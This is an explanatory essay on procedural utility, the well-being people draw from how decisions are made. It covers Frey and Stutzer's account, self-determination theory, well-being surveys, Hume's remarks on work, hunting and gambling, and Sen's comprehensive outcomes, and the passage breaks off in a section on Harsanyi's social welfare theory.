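# Procedural utility: whether the way decisions are made contributes to well-being

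## What does procedural utility mean?

Procedural utility is the well-being people get from the process that leads to a result, apart from the result itself. The term comes from economics, where "utility" has meant both a person's well-being and, in a later usage, whatever the person's choices show them to want. *Introducing Procedural Utility* (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003) begins with members of a university faculty who completely agree with a decision but are unhappy because they weren't properly consulted. A theory that considers only outcomes has trouble explaining this, because they support the decision. Shiri Cohen Kaminitz, in *Contemporary Procedural Utility and Hume’s Early Idea of Utility*, finds a very similar idea in the work of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume.

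Outcome utility is the well-being that comes from results, such as income, goods or policies. To distinguish it from procedural utility, one has to keep the result the same and vary how it comes about. The economist Frank Hahn devised three such comparisons, which appear in *Evolution and Theoretical Implications of the Utility Concept* (2025), a review of what economists have meant by "utility". A person takes a certain job at a certain wage, either by choice or because someone forces them to. A soldier goes on a dangerous mission as a volunteer or under orders. Someone gives part of their income to charity freely or under compulsion. If *A* is the action and *Q(A)* is the goods that result from it, an economist who counts only results writes utility as *U(Q(A))*, which is the same for the volunteer and the soldier under orders. Hahn writes it as *U(A, Q(A))*. The action then affects utility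 directly as well as through its results, so the two soldiers' utility can differ.

Holding the result constant is harder outside a thought experiment. The faculty may resent not being consulted because they expect the next decision made without them to be a bad one. Consultation would then have only instrumental value, meaning value because of what it brings about, and their unhappiness would be about later results. Frey and Stutzer (2004) point out in *Beyond Outcomes* that the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker explained the wish for a say in roughly this way, as a wish to influence what happens. Evidence for procedural utility has to show that this explanation is not enough.

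### Utility as choice and utility as experience

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who made the word "utility" famous, defined it in terms of pleasure and pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this experienced utility. They distinguish it from decision utility, the weight a result carries in a decision, which economists infer from people's choices. They give the example of a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have equal decision utility for him but quite different experienced utility.

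Economists of the late nineteenth century used "utility" in a sense close to Bentham's. *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands, 2007) sets out and then challenges the standard account, in which these economists treated utility as an amount of felt satisfaction. One basket of goods might give a consumer 20 units and another 25. Critics objected that this approach relied on introspection, which was no longer accepted as scientific observation by the early twentieth century. The "ordinalists" of the 1930s kept the ranking and dropped the amounts. Their theory required only that the consumer rank one basket above the other, which the numbers 1 and 2 express as well as 20 and 25. In 1938, Paul Samuelson went further and tried to rebuild the theory on observed behaviour alone.

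Kahneman and colleagues describe two arguments that economists usually give for leaving experience out of the concept of utility. The first is that nobody can observe or measure another person's feelings. The second is that there is no need to, because rational people who want to feel good will choose accordingly. Cooter and Rappoport, in *Were the Ordinalists Wrong About Welfare Economics?*, deny that the shift to ordinalism was scientific progress, because they think the ordinalists were asking different questions from their predecessors and so cannot have answered the old ones better.

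Utility can include preferences about process. If utility is whatever accounts for people's choices, then someone who gives up money to have a say has a utility for having a say. Frey and colleagues stress that economic theory has been open to this in principle since the 1930s. In practice, economists restricted the concept through what they ranked, which was baskets of goods in consumer theory and mostly money payoffs in game theory. Frey and Stutzer show the difficulty with the example of a person who insists on making a decision herself although she expects to do worse, on average, than if she delegated it. An economist who records only her results will find her preferences inconsistent, because those results leave out the control she chose to keep. That control could count as another outcome if "outcome" covers everything a person values, but economists have not used the word that way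 in their models.

### The definition

Frey and colleagues define procedural utility as the well-being people gain from "living and acting under institutionalized processes", insofar as those processes support a positive sense of self by meeting certain psychological needs. The definition has three building blocks:

- Utility means well-being, broadly enough to take in pleasure and pain, moods, and satisfaction with life. A researcher can therefore look for it by asking people how they are.
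- The well-being has a non-instrumental source. It comes from the process or institution, independently of the results that the process delivers.
- People have a sense of self. They care how they see themselves and how others see them, and they draw conclusions about both from the way decisions reach them.

Tying procedural utility to people's sense of self makes it possible to predict which processes they will like. Otherwise, the term could cover anything people happen to like about a process. Frey and colleagues predict that democracy will increase well-being because it strengthens people's perception that they govern their own lives, and that hierarchy will reduce it because a superior's authority weakens that perception.

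The needs come from self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation. Its founders, Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, define a need as an innate psychological "nutriment", something a person must have in order to grow and stay well. They name three needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. Autonomy is the experience of organising one's own actions and being their cause. Competence is the experience of being effective in dealing with one's surroundings. Relatedness is connection with other people. Deci and Ryan claim that nobody develops healthily while any of the three is neglected, whether or not the person consciously values it. By the same test, they exclude acquisitiveness and self-abasement, which the psychologist Henry Murray had listed as needs, because many people are healthy without much of either. *Building a Science of Motivated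 Persons* (Ryan, Deci and colleagues, 2021) describes a worldwide body of research on the theory that was still expanding rapidly.

The way the faculty settles who teaches what could serve or frustrate each need. If the head of department asks lecturers to propose their own courses, they carry out their own plans, whereas a finished timetable makes them carry out someone else's and reduces their autonomy. A lecturer who points out a clash and then sees the timetable change has affected her surroundings, which serves competence, while a suggestion form that nobody reads frustrates it. Relatedness depends on what the procedure implies about a person's place in the group. A head who hears out the junior staff treats them as members of the department, unlike one who consults only the professors. Frey and colleagues similarly explain that "voice", the chance to state one's view before someone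 else decides, appeals to people because it serves autonomy and competence and is a sign of their standing.

Frey and Stutzer's idea of relatedness seems to be a little wider than Deci and Ryan's and to include a person's standing in a group. They also draw on Allan Lind and Tom Tyler's group-value model, a separate theory centered on that standing. The difference matters for testing, because a person could feel respected by a tax office without feeling connected to anyone in it.

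People can benefit from satisfying a need in this sense without being motivated by it. Deci and Ryan describe a man who sits down at a keyboard in the evening and becomes absorbed in the music. He would not enjoy it if someone coerced him or if the piece were too hard for him, so his enjoyment depends on autonomy and competence. But he plays because the music interests him. In the same way, a fair hearing might do a person good even if she never sought autonomy.

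### How surveys measure well-being

Because utility here means well-being, Frey and Stutzer measure it through subjective well-being, a person's own report of how life feels or how it is going. For their study of political rights in Switzerland, they used answers from more than 6,000 residents to one question: "How satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?" Respondents answered on a ten-point scale from "completely dissatisfied" to "completely satisfied", and the average was 8.2.

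Nearly the same question is now routine in official statistics. *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that close to 90% of the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries were collecting data on life satisfaction by 2023. OECD guidance divides subjective well-being into life evaluation, which the Swiss question measures; affect, meaning feelings at a particular time; and eudaimonia, roughly the sense that one is living well and doing worthwhile things. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) measures affect by having people rate from 0 to 10 how much of yesterday they felt happy, worried, calm or sad, and eudaimonia by having them rate how worthwhile the things they do in life are.

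There is decent evidence that the answers are meaningful. Frey and Stutzer cite studies in which people who report being happy smile more in company, seem happy to their friends and spouses, and are less likely to kill themselves. But the answers also shift for reasons unrelated to people's lives. The OECD notes that people give higher scores over the telephone than face to face, and a question about income or political beliefs just beforehand can affect the answers that follow. These effects matter little for comparisons within one survey where everybody answers the same questions in the same way, but they matter more for comparisons between surveys.

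Another difficulty is that people can judge an experience differently afterwards from how it felt at the time. Kahneman and colleagues describe a trial with 682 patients undergoing a colonoscopy. For half of them, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination had finished, which was mildly uncomfortable but, for many patients, less painful than what came before. These patients were uncomfortable for longer, yet they rated the experience better afterwards than the other patients did. Similarly, someone might find a court hearing tedious but later look back on it with satisfaction. A life-satisfaction question could pick up that benefit, while a time diary, in which people mark each activity as pleasant or unpleasant, could show a loss.

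Measures of eudaimonia are a problem for research on procedural utility because they partly measure the needs that procedures may satisfy. The OECD's items include "I am able to do things that I really want and value in life", which is meant to capture autonomy, and another on the sense of accomplishment, which represents competence. If a researcher uses these items to measure well-being and finds that a procedure granting people more autonomy raises it, the result is partly circular because autonomy is included in the measure. Life satisfaction and affect are safer measures for testing whether meeting these needs makes people better off.

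### From institutions to gambling

Frey and colleagues divide the sources of procedural utility into two categories. The first is institutions themselves. For example, a constitution that secures freedom of speech may add to citizens' sense of self-worth, whatever policies result. The second is how other people treat them, as when a tax official is respectful to a taxpayer but the bill stays the same. The categories overlap because institutions shape how officials and managers behave, and people tend to judge an institution by the individuals they meet in it.

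Frey and Stutzer keep both headings and add another, for activities that a person values for their own sake. Their main example is gambling, which some people enjoy apart from anything they expect to win. They also extend the heading on treatment to include how people treat others, as well as how others treat them. For example, a seller may get satisfaction from being honest with a customer, whether or not the sale goes through.

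This widens the concept considerably. Nobody else is making decisions for the gambler, and it is not obvious which of the three needs roulette meets. In the earlier paper, Frey and colleagues mention gambling only in a footnote, where they remark that it may just be the consumption of something intangible, which standard economics can already handle. Some of what the wider concept covers would not count as procedural utility under that paper's definition. The 2025 review *Evolution and Theoretical Implications of the Utility Concept* widens it further with the example of a person who likes mowing the lawn and would lose that pleasure by hiring a gardener, even though the grass would end up just as short.

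Benz (2005), in *The Relevance of Procedural Utility for Economics*, distinguishes procedural utility from concern with outcome fairness, which is about how a result divides things between people, and from concern with the intentions behind what others do. Frey and Stutzer include reactions to intentions in the concept, such as taking an injury worse when one believes that the person who caused it had a criminal motive. There may be no right answer about how much the concept should cover, but evidence about one kind of case does not carry over to another, so we can't infer that citizens enjoy having referendums from the fact that gamblers enjoy betting.

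### Preferring a process, feeling better under it, and being better off

The statement that people value process can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

Procedural utility can mean that people prefer some processes to others. Frey and colleagues report a survey in which 900 people judged ways of choosing a site for a noxious facility. Negotiation was acceptable to 79% of them, a referendum to 39% and a lottery to 32%. Only 20% accepted a price system that pays people to take the facility, and 4% accepted one in which people pay to keep it away. Such preferences could also show up in wages, since workers who value how a firm makes decisions should accept somewhat lower pay there. This evidence concerns decision utility at most, and does not show whether people who live with negotiated decisions are happier than people who live with decisions made in other ways.

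Procedural utility can also mean that people feel better, or judge their lives to be going better, under some processes than under others. This is a claim about experienced utility, defined broadly to include people's judgments of their own lives. Testing it requires reports from people who live under different arrangements, as in the Swiss study. Preferring a process doesn't guarantee this benefit. Someone may fight for the right to decide and then find deciding a burden, and Frey and Stutzer observe that procedures can lower utility by being mentally taxing or by forcing a decision on people.

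Procedural utility can also mean that some processes are good for people. If a good life is a pleasant or satisfying one, a process is good for people when it makes them feel better, but on other views feeling better is only evidence of that. Deci and Ryan hold that people need autonomy even if they do not care about it, so in their theory what is good for people does not depend only on their preferences. Kahneman and colleagues are more cautious, applying their own measure only where a separate value judgement has already identified experienced utility as a relevant standard. Frey and colleagues move rather quickly from what people report to what makes them better off, and that step needs its own argument.

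### Where process should count for more

Frey and colleagues expect procedural utility to matter more when it is harder to leave. A customer who dislikes how a shop treats her can go to the shop next door, but a party to a lawsuit has to stay with the court hearing the case. So process should matter most in the courts, in dealings with the state and inside firms, and least in markets with many sellers.

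They find support in a survey by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler about a price rise for snow shovels on the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the respondents, 82% thought the rise unfair, compared with 63% for a similar rise in a situation where customers had more alternatives. The gap is in the expected direction, but it is not strong evidence. The two situations may differ in more than how easily customers could go elsewhere, and Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler explained the reaction by customers' sense of entitlement to the terms they were used to, not by procedure. The respondents were also judging whether an imaginary price was fair, not reporting how they felt.

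The effect should also vary with the result, but Frey and colleagues describe two opposing tendencies. People mind an unfair procedure more when the result goes against them. A fair procedure, however, makes a bad result harder to excuse. An employee whose pay falls after a fair review can blame only her own work, whereas after an unfair one she could blame the boss. Benz and Stutzer looked for the net effect in a representative sample of British workers. Those who had a say in questions of pay were more satisfied with what they earned, and the gain was about the same for the well paid and the badly paid. The two tendencies may cancel out, or both may be weak where pay is concerned.

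## Did Hume hold the idea before the economists?

Frey, Benz and Stutzer explained procedural utility with psychology from the late twentieth century, but people noticed long before then that they care about more than results. In *Contemporary Procedural Utility and Hume’s Early Idea of Utility*, Kaminitz calls Hume an early forerunner. Kaminitz also argues that Hume used the idea to justify commerce and that he points to a different approach to utility at the level of society. Hume counts as a forerunner in this sense if he had the idea first, whether or not the economists got it from him.

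Hume expressed the idea in remarks on trade, scholarship, hunting and gambling that he published between 1739 and 1752, but he never set it out as a theory.

### Work as its own reward

In Hume's time, some moralists blamed even harmless luxuries for corrupting society, while others praised even vicious ones as good for it. Hume tries to correct both sides in his 1752 essay *Of Refinement in the Arts*. He begins by arguing that people are happiest in ages when manufacturing, trade and the arts flourish.

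Hume starts from a common view that happiness combines action, pleasure and indolence, by which he means the rest people need because nobody can keep up work or pleasure without a break. The right proportions vary from person to person, but anyone who entirely lacks one of the three will enjoy the others less. Hume argues that when industry flourishes, people are always busy and "enjoy, as their reward, the occupation itself", along with the pleasures that their work earns them. If industry disappeared, they would lose both. They would not enjoy the idleness left to them either, because he thinks rest is pleasant only after work.

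A weaver in such an age gets outcome utility from her earnings and a separate satisfaction from being busy at the loom. Somebody who judged commerce only by the goods it supplies would therefore underestimate it. To that extent Hume justifies commerce by its process, as Kaminitz maintains, but most of his other arguments in the essay concern results. He credits industry with spreading knowledge, making people more humane, and giving the state a store of labour it can use for war. Charles VIII of France exhausted his country by taking about 20,000 men to Italy, whereas Louis XIV, in a more industrious age, kept more than 400,000 under arms. A reader who thought of work as drudgery could still favour commerce for these results.

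The enjoyment of work matters more to the argument of *Of Interest*, another essay from the same collection, where Hume tries to explain why interest rates are low in trading nations. He attributes the low rates to people's habits rather than to plentiful money, the usual explanation, because he thinks more money only raises prices. No human craving, he writes, is "more constant and insatiable than that for exercise and employment". A landowner who lives on his rents has nothing to do, so he runs from one amusement to the next and borrows to pay for them. A merchant's work satisfies the craving, so he loses the thirst for amusement. Because each effort also brings him a profit, he gradually acquires a passion for gain. Merchants therefore save and lend, landowners borrow, and a country with many merchants has low interest rates.

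Here, a liking for a process turns into a liking for its result. The merchant started working because he needed something to do, but watching his fortune grow becomes his greatest pleasure. If a researcher asked him why he works, he could truthfully say it was for the money, and his answer would leave out the craving for activity that made him start.

### Why the hunter ignores crows

Hume had examined this kind of enjoyment more closely in his first book, *A Treatise of Human Nature*. In the section *Of curiosity, or the love of truth*, he asks why people enjoy discovering truths. He compares two ways of finding that two bodies are equal, measuring them with compasses and proving it mathematically. The conclusion is equally correct either way, so its correctness can't be the only source of the pleasure people take in proofs. They love to follow a mathematician's demonstration, but they get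 little pleasure from simply being told the answer, even by someone they trust completely. Hume concludes that the pleasure comes mainly from exercising the mind on something difficult.

These comparisons have the same form as Frank Hahn's comparison of the volunteer with the soldier under orders, and they are probably the best evidence for calling Hume a forerunner. They are not perfectly controlled, however, because someone who follows the proof also learns why the two bodies are equal, which measuring with compasses does not show. Part of the extra pleasure may come from that knowledge, which is a result of the procedure rather than the procedure itself.

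Hume then adds that the truth must seem important as well as being difficult to discover. Some philosophers ruined their health and neglected their fortunes in search of truths they thought useful to the world, although they otherwise showed no concern for it. They would have lost all interest if someone had convinced them that their discoveries were of no consequence. Hume is puzzled that they needed their work to have consequences they didn't care about.

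Hume's answer begins with a man who inspects a city's fortifications and enjoys seeing how well they suit their purpose. His pleasure comes from a faint sympathy with the inhabitants, even if he is their enemy. Hume concedes that such a faint feeling could not sustain years of study, but he argues that the pleasure of study comes chiefly from the thinking. The subject's importance is needed only to hold the scholar's attention, without which the thinking would give no pleasure.

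Hunting works in the same way. Hume imagines a very rich man, not greedy at all, who goes out shooting. His pleasure consists in the movement, the attention, the difficulty and the uncertainty. He enjoys shooting partridges and pheasants but not crows and magpies, because he considers partridges fit for the table and crows useless. He is pleased to come home with half a dozen woodcocks after several hours, but not for the value of the meat, since he would ignore a profit ten times as great in any other business. During the hunt, he also comes to care about the birds themselves and is sorry when he misses.

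Hume's account is unusual because the enjoyment of the hunt and the value of the birds depend on each other. The simplest way to include process in utility is to add a separate term for it. In Hahn's notation, this gives *U = f(Q) + g(A)*, where *f(Q)* is the value of the birds and *g(A)* is the enjoyment of the hunt. On that formula, shooting crows should be as enjoyable as shooting partridges if the two are equally challenging, and only the value of the birds should differ. For Hume, however, the enjoyment disappears when the quarry seems worthless, although it does not grow in proportion to the quarry's worth. The value of the birds also depends on the hunt, because a man who has spent all morning after a woodcock wants it more than he did at breakfast.

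Hume's sharpest example is gambling. Gamblers give up a sure gain in order to play, but they don't enjoy playing for nothing, so neither the money nor the game alone explains their pleasure. He compares the combination to two clear liquids that become opaque and coloured when mixed. It makes no sense to ask how much of the colour came from each liquid, and there may likewise be no answer to how much of a gambler's pleasure is procedural. A researcher who removed the stakes to isolate the enjoyment of the game would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the game contributes nothing.

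Hume seems to overstate his case, since plenty of people play cards without betting and many anglers throw back every fish they catch. But the card players still try to win and the anglers still try to land the fish. It is plausible that people enjoy such pursuits only if they take the end seriously, even when it is of no use to them afterwards. A game of chess is not much fun against somebody who doesn't care who wins. If the same condition applies to decisions, people will get little from having a say in a matter they think trivial, and an experiment with trivial stakes could miss a benefit that exists when the stakes are real.

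It can be worth pursuing an end the hard way even when there is an easier way to get it. In "The Stoic", one of four essays on happiness he published in 1742, Hume describes hunters who leave behind animals that would make an excellent meal and go into the forest before dawn for prey that is harder to catch. If he is right, people could go on enjoying their work even when someone else, or a machine, could produce the result more easily.

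### Enjoying the pursuit

Peasants in non-commercial societies are busy too, but Hume thought that commerce in particular would make people happier. Matson (2024) explains why in *New Paternalism Meets Older Wisdom*. According to Matson, Hume believed that happiness lies largely in the process of satisfying one's preferences, and less in having them satisfied. Commerce helps because it keeps giving people new things to want. In "Of Commerce", also from 1752, Hume describes farmers who produce no more than they need because they could not exchange a surplus for anything they would enjoy. Foreign luxuries then give people an idea of a more splendid life, and they begin to work for it. Like the hunter's partridges, the luxuries make the effort seem worthwhile, although much of the satisfaction comes from the effort itself.

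This reading connects the essays on trade with the *Treatise* and explains why Hume did not simply recommend keeping people busy. Matson goes further and holds that satisfying one's preferences is a relatively small part of happiness for Hume, but the evidence for that is thinner. In *Of Refinement in the Arts*, Hume lists pleasure next to action without ranking them. In the *Treatise*, he puts the activity first, but he is writing about study, hunting and gambling rather than life in general. The strongest statement is in "The Stoic", where labour is the "chief ingredient" of happiness, but Hume did not write that essay simply in his own voice. *‘The sentiments of sects’*, a study of the four essays, quotes his warning that in them "a certain Character is personated". Hume is more moderate in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, where he does write in his own voice. He calls man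 "an active being" but adds that the mind needs relaxation, and he recommends a mixed kind of life.

Matson contrasts Hume with the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who thought that commercial society condemns people to chronic dissatisfaction because they want more than their neighbours have, and their neighbours keep getting richer. On Matson's reading, Hume also thought that people compare themselves with others, but he considered the striving itself satisfying. Matson finds the same idea in the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1922 that people chiefly want "more and better wants".

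The *Treatise* itself contains a difficulty for this optimism. Hume holds that a pursuit needs some success to be enjoyable and that disappointment hurts. A hunter who misses can try again the next day, and his failure does not depend on anyone else's success. In a race for status, however, one person's rise leaves others behind, so some competitors are bound to be disappointed. Hume does think an amusement can be pleasant on the whole despite some pain, but he says this about gambling for entertainment, and it is less convincing for a merchant who loses his place in society.

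### What Hume meant by "utility"

When Hume writes in the hunting passage that the chase needs "an idea of utility", he means that the hunter must think of the birds as useful. This is almost the reverse of the economists' usage, since Hume's word refers to the result of the hunt and not to the hunter's enjoyment of the chase.

Hume kept to this meaning in his later book *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. In the section "Why Utility pleases," he writes that "usefulness is only a tendency to a certain end" and that nothing can please people as a means if they are indifferent to its end. For example, a person who knows something about navigation finds a ship with a wide, swelling prow more beautiful than one with perfectly regular proportions, which would sail badly. Hume contrasts the useful with the immediately agreeable, meaning what is pleasant in itself, and the book has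 separate sections on the two kinds of quality. The pleasure of the chase would presumably count as agreeable, not useful. In Hume's vocabulary, "procedural utility" would be close to a contradiction, because it would mean usefulness apart from anything the process is useful for.

The meaning of "utility" changed gradually. *Evolution and Theoretical Implications of the Utility Concept* recounts that even Bentham first defined utility as a property of objects, their tendency to produce benefit or pleasure, and that later writers came to use the word for the benefit itself. Hume's use of the word is therefore no evidence that he had the economists' idea. His remarks on pleasure, satisfaction and occupation are much better evidence.

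Hume's usage may also help with Kaminitz's claim about utility at the level of society. When Hume calls a trait or practice useful, he asks whose interest it serves, and often it is the public's. He observes that people approve of an enemy's brave deed even when it harms them, and takes this to show that they care about more than their own advantage. He asks whether a society's practices tend to serve the people who live under them, whereas an economist might assess the society by adding up how satisfied each person is.

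Sugden (2021), in *Hume’s experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences*, gives a reason why Hume's theory would not easily support such a sum. Hume thought that the pleasures of music and of wine are very different sensations with only a distant resemblance, so there is no single quantity of pleasure to maximise. Sugden shows how Hume could still assess institutions, using the example of rules that protect property, allow people to transfer it by consent, and make them keep promises. A person can see that she benefits from these rules without knowing what she will want in ten years' time, because they will help her to get it whatever it turns out to be. This differs from adding up satisfactions, but it is not an argument from procedural utility either, because the value of the rules is instrumental and lies in what people can obtain under them.

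### Preferences without a utility function

Many economists assume that each person has a stable and consistent ranking of everything she might choose. Sugden argues that Hume's theory of mind leaves no room for such a ranking, because it treats desires as feelings that come and go with a person's circumstances. In Sugden's example, someone who normally prefers tea at breakfast smells another person's coffee one morning and wants that instead. He is not mistaken about what he really prefers, because he has no hidden ranking to be mistaken about. In an earlier paper, *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory*, Sugden (2006) opposes the common view that Hume thought choices rational when they best satisfy a person's desires. Hume denied that actions can be rational at all, and Sugden does not regard this as a gap that needs filling.

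Sugden observes that Hume contrasts the entertainment of gambling with the player's "interest", which Sugden takes to mean roughly her power to satisfy the self-interested desires she can expect to have later. A gambler who turns down a sure gain acts against her interest in this sense, but Hume has no grounds to call her irrational. Frey and Stutzer's woman who insists on deciding for herself would not have puzzled him either, since he never assumed that people rank only results. He noticed that people enjoy more than results, which came to look like an anomaly only under a later theory.

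Sugden also points out that some desires in Hume's theory do not come from the thought of pleasure. Hunger makes people want to eat because the body needs food, and the pleasure comes from satisfying the desire. The craving for employment may be similar. If so, it resembles what Deci and Ryan call a need, because people would suffer from idleness even if they never thought of work as a pleasure. Hume's restless landowner fits that description quite well.

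### How good is the match?

Whether Hume was a forerunner depends on how broadly procedural utility is defined. Frey and Stutzer's broader definition includes gambling, and by that definition he clearly was, since he analysed the gambler's pleasure more than 250 years before them. His explanation also overlaps with theirs, because a hunter who enjoys a difficult shot and needs some success is satisfying something very like the need for competence. Hume wrote about what people enjoy as well as what they choose, so his claim concerns both experienced utility and decision utility.

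The match is much weaker for the original definition, which concerns people's lives under institutions. Nobody makes decisions for the hunter, asks for his opinion or treats him unfairly. The economists' procedures are mostly ways of deciding something, such as a vote or a hearing, whereas Hume's examples are activities, such as hunting. He comes closest to institutions in *Of Refinement in the Arts*, where he describes a middle class of merchants and tradesmen who want equal laws to secure their property and protect them from tyranny. He does not suggest that living under equal laws is satisfying apart from this protection.

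Hume did have one idea that the institutional version needs. The definition relies on people's sense of self, and Hume had a detailed theory of that in his account of pride. As Matson explains, Hume thought that people feel happier when they appear happy to others, and that an object makes its owner proud only if other people can see its merits. But his examples are houses, clothes and personal qualities. His theory could easily cover the pride a man feels when a court listens to him and the shame he feels when it ignores him, though Hume does not extend it this way in the passages about occupation.

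Hume and the economists are closest in tracing the pleasure to the process, but Hume thinks the hunter would feel none if the birds were worthless, so the enjoyment still depends on the result. This adds to the modern concept, and it implies that a measured benefit from a process may disappear when people stop caring about what the process is for.

The most obvious omission from Hume's account of work is autonomy. Frey and colleagues would expect Hahn's worker to be better off for having chosen the job freely. Hume's remarks on the pleasure of occupation give no reason to expect this, because a worker forced into the same job would be just as busy.

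## Is a valued process just one more outcome?

An economist could accept everything Hume noticed about the hunter and still see no need for a special kind of utility. The hunter's woodcock and his enjoyable morning are both outcomes of going out. The faculty members valued a hearing and didn't get one, which is also an outcome. If anything a person values can count as an outcome, then procedural utility is just a form of outcome utility.

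A nearly opposite complaint is that the concept explains too much. Suppose a woman is offered a better-paid job. If she turns it down, a believer in procedural utility can say that she disliked the way the firm makes decisions. If she takes it, he can say that she didn't dislike the firm's process enough to refuse. Because the concept can explain either choice, it gives him no reason to expect one more than the other.

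### What the concept has to predict

Frey and colleagues accept that procedural utility is an outcome in the broadest sense, but they reply that economists use the word more narrowly, and that this affects the conclusions economists reach. Their example is New Institutional Economics, a school that compares institutions by the results they deliver to the people involved. If a vote and a manager's order would lead to the same working hours, this comparison gives no reason to prefer either, though the workers may be happier with the vote.

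An economist could treat satisfaction with the vote as one more outcome, without creating a new category. Frey and colleagues defend the category by comparing it with transaction costs, the costs of making and enforcing a deal, such as those of finding a supplier and haggling over terms. Economics could already treat these like any other costs before they had a name, but the name proved useful. Economists came to predict, for example, that a firm will tend to make a part itself if the part fits only its own machines, because bargaining with a single specialised supplier is expensive. By this standard, procedural utility deserves its own name if it leads to predictions that economists would otherwise miss.

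Frey and Stutzer concede that the idea can be criticised as tautological. They add that economists often use standard theory in the same way, by assuming that every change in behaviour reflects a change in costs or prices. That may be true, but it doesn't make procedural utility any more informative. Their better answer is that researchers must specify the conditions under which a process affects behaviour or well-being.

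Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, show how little a theory says without such conditions. They study the pleasure or displeasure that people take in risk itself. On the most general version of this idea, a person prefers a sure thing *x* to a gamble *P* (or is indifferent) exactly when

*W(x) ≥ W(P) − C(x, P)*

Here *W* is the value of each option apart from any feeling about gambling, and *C* is how much the person dislikes gambling in that particular comparison. If someone picks a gamble worth 50 over a sure thing worth 80, we can set *C* at −31 and say that she got 31 units of pleasure from the risk. Because *C* can take any value in each new comparison, the formula fits every possible set of choices, even those of a person who prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. It makes predictions only if *C* has to follow some rule, such as being the same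 for every gamble.

Before looking at the data on a vote, a court hearing or any other process, a researcher has to say which feature of the process should matter, to whom, in which direction, and what must stay the same in the comparison. Frey and colleagues do some of this when they predict that hierarchy lowers well-being by frustrating autonomy. That prediction would fail if closely supervised workers were as satisfied as similar workers who planned their own day. But their theory includes three needs, so someone could still defend the theory by saying that the supervisors had made up for the lost autonomy by giving workers a sense of belonging. The researcher therefore has to say in advance which need the process serves, and preferably measure whether it does.

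Researchers sometimes bring in the concept only after seeing a result. *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* (2024) reports an experiment in which most subjects chose to learn an uncertain value gradually but an uncertain probability all at once. Several standard theories don't explain the difference. The paper attributes it to "process utility", which concerns how people process information. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the pattern that suggested it can't also be an independent test of it.

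### Putting the history into the result

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, treated process as part of what people choose, but not as an ordinary good. In his 1997 paper *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, he describes a guest at a garden party who spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host led her to it, but she won't rush to it herself, so she sits in a less comfortable one. Sen calls the final seating arrangement a "culmination outcome". A "comprehensive outcome" also includes how people came to sit where they do, especially who chose the seats.

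If only the seating counts, the guest seems inconsistent, because she likes one chair best and picks another. Her choice makes sense once we include how she comes to sit in a chair. She would most like to be shown to the comfortable chair, but she would rather take a plain one than grab the comfortable one, so she is still choosing the best option open to her.

Sen's distinction lets consequentialists, who judge actions entirely by their consequences, value fair procedures for their own sake, which critics often suppose they can't do. Suppose a guilty man goes to prison for two years, either after a proper trial or after one in which the judge never let him speak. A consequentialist who looks only at the sentence has to treat the two cases as equally good. One who ranks comprehensive outcomes can say that the unfair trial makes the second case worse, much as a reward function for an AI system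 can score whole histories instead of final states. She doesn't have to treat the right to a fair trial as absolute, and could still approve of one unfair trial if it were the only way to prevent five others.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop adding detail. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine several attempts to defend rules of rational choice by describing outcomes more finely. One concerns another of Sen's polite guests, who takes the medium slice of cake when the host offers a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when only the small and the medium are offered. This breaks a basic rule of consistency, under which she should still pick the medium slice after the large one has gone if she picks it from all three.

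She wants to avoid taking the largest slice. If the medium slice is described as "the second largest" on one plate and "the largest" on the other, it is no longer the same option, and she has not broken the rule. But then the two plates have no options in common, so the rule has nothing to apply to. It holds only vacuously, as Baccelli and Mongin say, and would hold even for a guest who picked slices at random.

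A person's choice may also change for reasons unrelated to process. In another of Sen's examples, a woman is happy to go to an acquaintance's home for tea, but stays away once he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. She has learned something about him from the offer, and she might also have stayed away if she had heard it from a neighbour.

Baccelli and Mongin quote earlier decision theorists who worried about this freedom to redescribe outcomes. Howard Raiffa complained that with such flexibility "no longer is zero the same as zero", because winning nothing with regret had become a different result from winning nothing without it. Amos Tversky warned that with no limits on redescription the theory would be empty, both as an account of what people do and as advice on what they should do. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz nevertheless observes that philosophers commonly explain away apparent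 violations of expected utility theory in this way.

Philosophers have proposed limits. John Broome would treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier objects that someone may not actually have the rational preference that would excuse her choices. The cake eater might be confused rather than polite. Baccelli and Mongin prefer to go by the person's actual preferences, although they admit that these can be hard to discover. It is much easier to ask a guest whether she was being polite than to ask someone whether she distinguishes between two ways of winning nothing.

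Frey and colleagues' three needs could limit what counts as procedural utility. Two histories with the same result would count as different only if they differed in how they served autonomy, competence or relatedness. For example, it would matter whether a judge let the defendant speak, but not what colour the courtroom was. The rule would exclude some things that people enjoy about processes, perhaps including the suspense of roulette, but it would make the theory falsifiable.

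### Diamond's coin toss

Fair lotteries show more exactly what redescription achieves. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) traces the underlying theory of social welfare to two papers by the economist John Harsanyi from 1953 and 1955. Harsanyi built on the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which the value of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability of that result. He argued that if individuals and society both follow this theory, and society respects preferences that everyone shares, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

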